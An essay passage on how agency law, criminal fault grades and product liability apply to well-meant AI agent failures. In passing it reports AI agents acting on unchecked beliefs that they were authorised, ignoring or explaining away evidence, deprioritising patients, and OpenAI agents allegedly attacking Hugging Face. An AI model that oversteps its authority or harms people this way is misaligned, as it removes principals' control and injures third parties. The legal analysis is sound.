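The law of agency applies when one person, the agent, agrees to act for another, the principal, and under the principal's control, as an auctioneer or a business manager does. Courts already judge agents by something close to what the principal would have said if asked. An AI isn't a legal person, so it can't be an agent in this sense. But judges have long sorted well-meant failures by human agents without dividing them into bad motives and poor ability.

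### What the agent reasonably understood

American lawyers usually start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. Under section 2.02 (reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency*), an agent has authority to do what the principal's words and conduct call for, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. That authority depends on how the agent "reasonably understands" those words, conduct and objectives when deciding how to act. If Pat asks Anne to drive a package across the country, Anne may buy petrol at Pat's expense, but not a games console.

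An agent who knows what the principal means by a word must use that meaning, however odd it is. Otherwise the agent must read the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would. Suppose the café owner had asked a human assistant to order "the usual" amount of milk. An assistant who knew the owner meant 20 litres would have no authority to order 16. A new assistant who found only last winter's order for 16 litres in the book probably would have that authority.

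A reasonable reading also takes into account everything of which the agent has "notice". In the Restatement, this includes both the facts agents know and those they should know to do their duty. A human programmer who wrote the retry module without opening the payment logs might therefore have acted without authority if a competent programmer would have opened them. Paul Christiano would call that programmer aligned, but agency law protects an honest belief about what the principal wants only if the belief is also reasonable.

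Deborah DeMott, the legal scholar who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015) that agents must interpret instructions as they reasonably understand the principal would wish at the time they act. This duty is closest to intentions among Iason Gabriel's targets. An agent is an extension of the principal, unlike a trustee, who takes the principal's place and acts in a beneficiary's best interests. A broker who thinks his client would be better off with bonds can tell her so, but he has to buy the shares she asked for.

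### Who bears the loss

In *Talge Mahogany Co v Yeager Manufacturing Co* (reproduced by Cetient), a company asked a man named Carter "to sit in and plug for us" at a creditors' meeting. A dispute followed over how much authority this gave him, and the jury accepted Carter's reading. The Supreme Court of North Carolina found the phrase "ambiguous and equivocal" and upheld the verdict. If an instruction has several fair meanings and the agent is misled into following the wrong one, the principal must honour what the agent did, and the agent owes nothing. The company therefore had to bear the loss caused by its vague wording.

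Counsel Stack's *Kinnear v. Powell* cites an English case, *Ireland v. Livingston*, for the same rule. Livingston had ordered 500 tons of sugar from Mauritius, give or take 50. His agents could find only about 400 tons at his price, so they shipped that. Livingston refused the shipment, but in 1872 the House of Lords decided for the agents because they had acted in good faith on a reading his letter allowed.

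This seems fair when the principal could easily have written a clearer letter, but less fair when the agent could just as easily have asked. English law deals with this partly through a duty of care. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Philipp v Barclays Bank, the Quincecare duty and APP fraud*, a bank may be liable to its customer if it fails to clarify an objectively ambiguous instruction.

But the duty doesn't help a customer whose instruction is clear but unwise. Fraudsters deceived Mrs Philipp into telling Barclays to send them money, and she argued that the bank should not have obeyed. The UK Supreme Court rejected this in 2023. Lord Leggatt, quoted in Guildhall Chambers' *Philipp v Barclays Bank plc* (2023), confined the duty of care to instructions that are unclear or leave "the bank with a choice about how to carry out the instruction". That rule may suit a bank, whose customers mostly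 want it to pay promptly, but it would be a poor one for a coding agent, since the shop owner's order to "pay again" was also clear.

The Restatement has separate duties of care and authority. Agents must show the care, competence and diligence that is normal for agents in similar circumstances. They must also stay within their authority and follow lawful instructions, as set out in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Suppose Priya asks Leo to sell her piano for "about £2,000":

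| What Leo does | Within his authority? | Careful? | Who should bear the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells it for £1,900, which Priya thinks is too little | Yes | Yes | Priya |
| Sells it for £2,000, but hands it over before the buyer's cheque clears, and the cheque bounces | Yes | No | Leo |
| Sells it for £1,200, because he honestly thinks "about" covers that | No | No | Leo |
| Gets £1,900 from a well-checked buyer after Priya has told him to wait, because he is sure she will be glad | No | Yes | Leo |

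Leo means well in every case. In the last row he is also competent, but he is still in the wrong, as a human programmer would be for deleting data during a freeze, however carefully. If Leo sold the piano cheaply to his cousin as a favour, he would also breach his duty of loyalty, the duty most closely tied to motive.

If Priya had led the buyer to believe that Leo could agree to any price, she might have to accept the £1,200 and then claim the shortfall from Leo.

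### Four grades of fault

Criminal courts pay much more attention to a person's state of mind. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute completed in 1962, has strongly influenced how American states define fault. UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* reproduces the code's four grades of fault. People act purposely if causing the result is their "conscious object", and knowingly if they are aware that it is practically certain. They act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not. Recklessness and negligence also require conduct that falls grossly below the standard we expect of other people.

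Omar, who demolished a building with somebody inside, could fall under any of these grades or none:

| Grade | What Omar had in mind |
|---|---|
| Purpose | He wanted to kill the person inside |
| Knowledge | He wanted only to finish by five, but he saw somebody at the window and knew that they would almost certainly die |
| Recklessness | He saw a light, realised that somebody might be inside, and carried on |
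| Negligence | He believed the building was empty, but any careful driver would have noticed the light |
| No fault | He believed the foreman, and there was no sign of anyone |

A false belief involves no fault if it is reasonable, but holding it is negligent if it is unreasonable enough. Ignoring a known risk is reckless. Opus 4.7 hardly checked its belief that it was authorised. A person who did the same without ever considering the risk would probably be negligent.

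When a statute doesn't specify a mental state, the Model Penal Code requires at least recklessness, so an honest mistake often defeats a charge even if it was careless. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a man collected spent bomb casings from a government range and sold them for scrap, thinking nobody wanted them. Gervais and Nay (2026) point out in *The Phantom Agent* that the Supreme Court refused to treat theft of government property as a crime that needs no guilty intent.

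Biased reasoning is harder to classify under the Code. One version of Omar explained away every sign that somebody was inside. If he convinced himself that the building was empty, he was not consciously disregarding a risk, so he may have been only negligent, even though he seems worse than somebody who never looked up. The Code treats awareness of a "high probability" that a fact exists as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes it doesn't exist.

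Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can also treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as though they knew it. The doctrine fits the grid AI that left the file of urgent defects unopened, but it fits Mythos 5 less well, because it read the evidence and explained it away.

### Mistakes about the law

Ignorance of the law is sometimes an excuse. Suppose Rosa takes a bicycle from her ex-husband's garage. If she mistakes it for her own, she has made a mistake of fact and hasn't tried to take anybody else's property. If she misreads their divorce settlement and thinks it gave her the bicycle, she has made a mistake of law, but she still hasn't tried to take anybody else's property. Under the Code, a mistake of law is a defence whenever it rules out the state of mind that the crime requires. If she knows the bicycle is his but thinks that taking things from an ex-husband isn't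 theft, she has no defence.

These mistakes of law can be hard to tell apart. England (2024), in *The Mistaken Law of Mistakes of Law*, observes that as criminal law has become more complex, the maxim that ignorance of the law is no excuse has increasingly seemed to conflict with the principle that a crime requires a guilty mind. The Code also makes exceptions for people who couldn't have known about a law because nobody had published it, and for people who reasonably relied on an official statement that turned out to be wrong.

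Rosa's last mistake resembles the Sumerian lord's, since she has her facts right. The Code's answer matches Elizabeth Harman's view that such ignorance doesn't excuse, but this is weak evidence that Harman is right about blame, because legislators have a practical reason to reject the excuse. If they accepted it, people would benefit from not finding out what the law is.

Illegality and immorality are also different things. The clinic's AI could have put ill patients last without breaking any law.

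### The chatbot that promised a refund

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the date of the ticket. This was false, and another page of the site contradicted it. Moffatt bought two flights and claimed the reduction, but Air Canada refused the claim.

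In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot, told people. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission". It treated the chatbot as part of the website, for which the airline was responsible. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt, the customer, had reasonably relied on it.

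The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It made two C$10 errors in adding up the fares, so by its own method the damages should have been C$670.88. It did not need to know what the chatbot was trying to do, and the airline would have owed the same sum for a typing error.

A company can also be responsible when its AI acts within the limits it was given. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an Indian government department whose AI may refund fees of up to 5,000 rupees. If the AI grants a refund within that limit because it has the facts wrong, it has still acted within its authority, and the department can't treat the mistake as somebody else's act.

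### Judging an AI without asking what it intended

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that courts should generally apply objective standards to AI programs. In their view, these programs don't have intentions as people do, so any rule that requires intent could let the people who use them escape liability. Courts could instead presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or compare the conduct of the people behind it with what a reasonable person would have done.

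They give two main reasons. The first is that subjective standards exist largely to protect human freedom. For example, if people could be sued for every false statement about a politician, some would be afraid to say true things as well. A program has no such freedom to protect. The second is that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI.

Ayres and Balkin give the example of a language model that invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person. They would ask whether the model's designers were careless, since they think it makes no sense to ask whether the model acted with malice. The designers should choose training material carefully, test the model, filter its output and keep updating it as problems appear. If different companies trained, adapted and hosted the model, each would have duties that fit its role.

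Gervais and Nay reply that the premise about intentions is unnecessary. Courts can't observe what anyone is thinking, so they infer intent from conduct, and they also attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. A court could therefore treat an AI's actions as intentional for a particular legal purpose and hold the people behind the AI responsible, without deciding whether it is conscious or giving it rights.

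In one experiment, an AI agent had to build a web server while researchers caused one failure after another, such as missing software and corrupted settings. It sometimes gave up, but in fifty trials it never switched to a different goal. Courts often take this sort of persistence as a sign of purpose.

The experiment shows that an AI can pursue a goal consistently, but a court would also need to know what the AI believed. Mythos 5 also pursued its flag persistently, but that didn't reveal whether it believed its victims were real. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, since both would attribute intentions to an AI when that is useful and hold people liable.

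Ayres and Balkin seem right about compensation, since Ana has lost £20 on an unwanted theatre ticket whether her AI was miscalibrated or cared too little about her money. But a trainer who knew only that the AI had behaved unreasonably couldn't tell which of these to fix. And if courts presumed that an AI intended every foreseeable result, they would no longer distinguish results it planned from those it caused by mistake.

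It is also unclear whether an AI should be held to the standard of a reasonable person or a reasonable AI. A person might reasonably skip 4,000 pages of payment logs that an AI could read in a minute.

### The European directive and the California suit

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, treats software and AI systems as products, so people can sue a producer without proving carelessness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that this strict liability covers even defects that arise from what the system learned after its release. If the producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court can presume the product was defective.

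Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The European Commission has withdrawn its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over AI when somebody was at fault.

Strict liability still doesn't cover every mistake. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and an AI that reasonably misreads a vague order may be as safe as anyone could expect. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, but not purely financial losses or data used for professional purposes. Neither Moffatt nor the customers whom the retry module charged twice could have used it to recover their money.

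In the United States, the question of who answers for an AI agent "remains unsettled", according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*. A California lawsuit over the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may help to settle it. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. In early December, this was still only an allegation.

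Foreseeability is an objective standard, of the kind Ayres and Balkin favour. If the court accepts it, California may not have to show that the agents knew they were doing wrong, only that OpenAI should have expected something like what they did. Evidence could still be a problem because, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes, the company that caused the harm held the main record of what had happened, both in this incident and in the ones involving Claude. The European presumption about withheld evidence is meant for situations like this.

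### Who must pay and who must repair

When Leo undersells the piano, the threat of having to pay may make him more careful next time. This doesn't work directly on an AI, which has no money and no reason to fear a court. Damages can prevent a second failure only if they give a person or company a reason to change the AI or how people use it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) therefore proposes using agency law to identify harms to avoid, and software to prevent them. For example, an online shop's ordering system can reject an order for a thousand pizzas.

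Sometimes the same person pays for an AI's mistake and repairs the system. Desai and Riedl mention a businessman whose AI quoted customers the wrong prices. He honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent more errors.

The person who has to pay for a mistake sometimes can't fix its cause. A small shop that rents a chatbot may have to honor false promises the chatbot makes, but it can't retrain the model. It can only add a warning to the chatbot's instructions or find another supplier. If the shop's contract lets it recover the money from the supplier, the cost passes to a company that can do more to fix the fault.

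When many people each lose a little, a misreading can also be worth preventing even if the law leaves the loss with them. Suppose a million people ask an assistant for a "biweekly" delivery, meaning every two weeks, and it orders one twice a week. Each loses £3 before noticing. Because the word is ambiguous, the rule in the Talge case would leave the loss with the customers, and hardly anyone would sue over £3 anyway. The trainer could teach the model to ask which meaning is intended, perhaps for £100,000, and save its users £3 million. A human agent's misreading affects one principal, so courts had little reason to plan for one that affects many people at once.

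Someone who did nothing wrong can still have a duty to put things right. The UK Supreme Court held that Barclays was entitled to carry out Mrs Philipp's instruction, but it let her go to trial on a separate claim that the bank should have taken reasonable steps to get the money back.

A company can also pay compensation without fixing the error. Air Canada admitted to Moffatt in February 2023 that its chatbot's words were misleading, and said it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. A year later the tribunal ordered the airline to pay, but didn't require it to correct the chatbot. If the airline had left the error in place, each passenger it misled would have had to bring a new claim. Later claimants would have found it easier to prove carelessness, though, because Air Canada already knew about the error.
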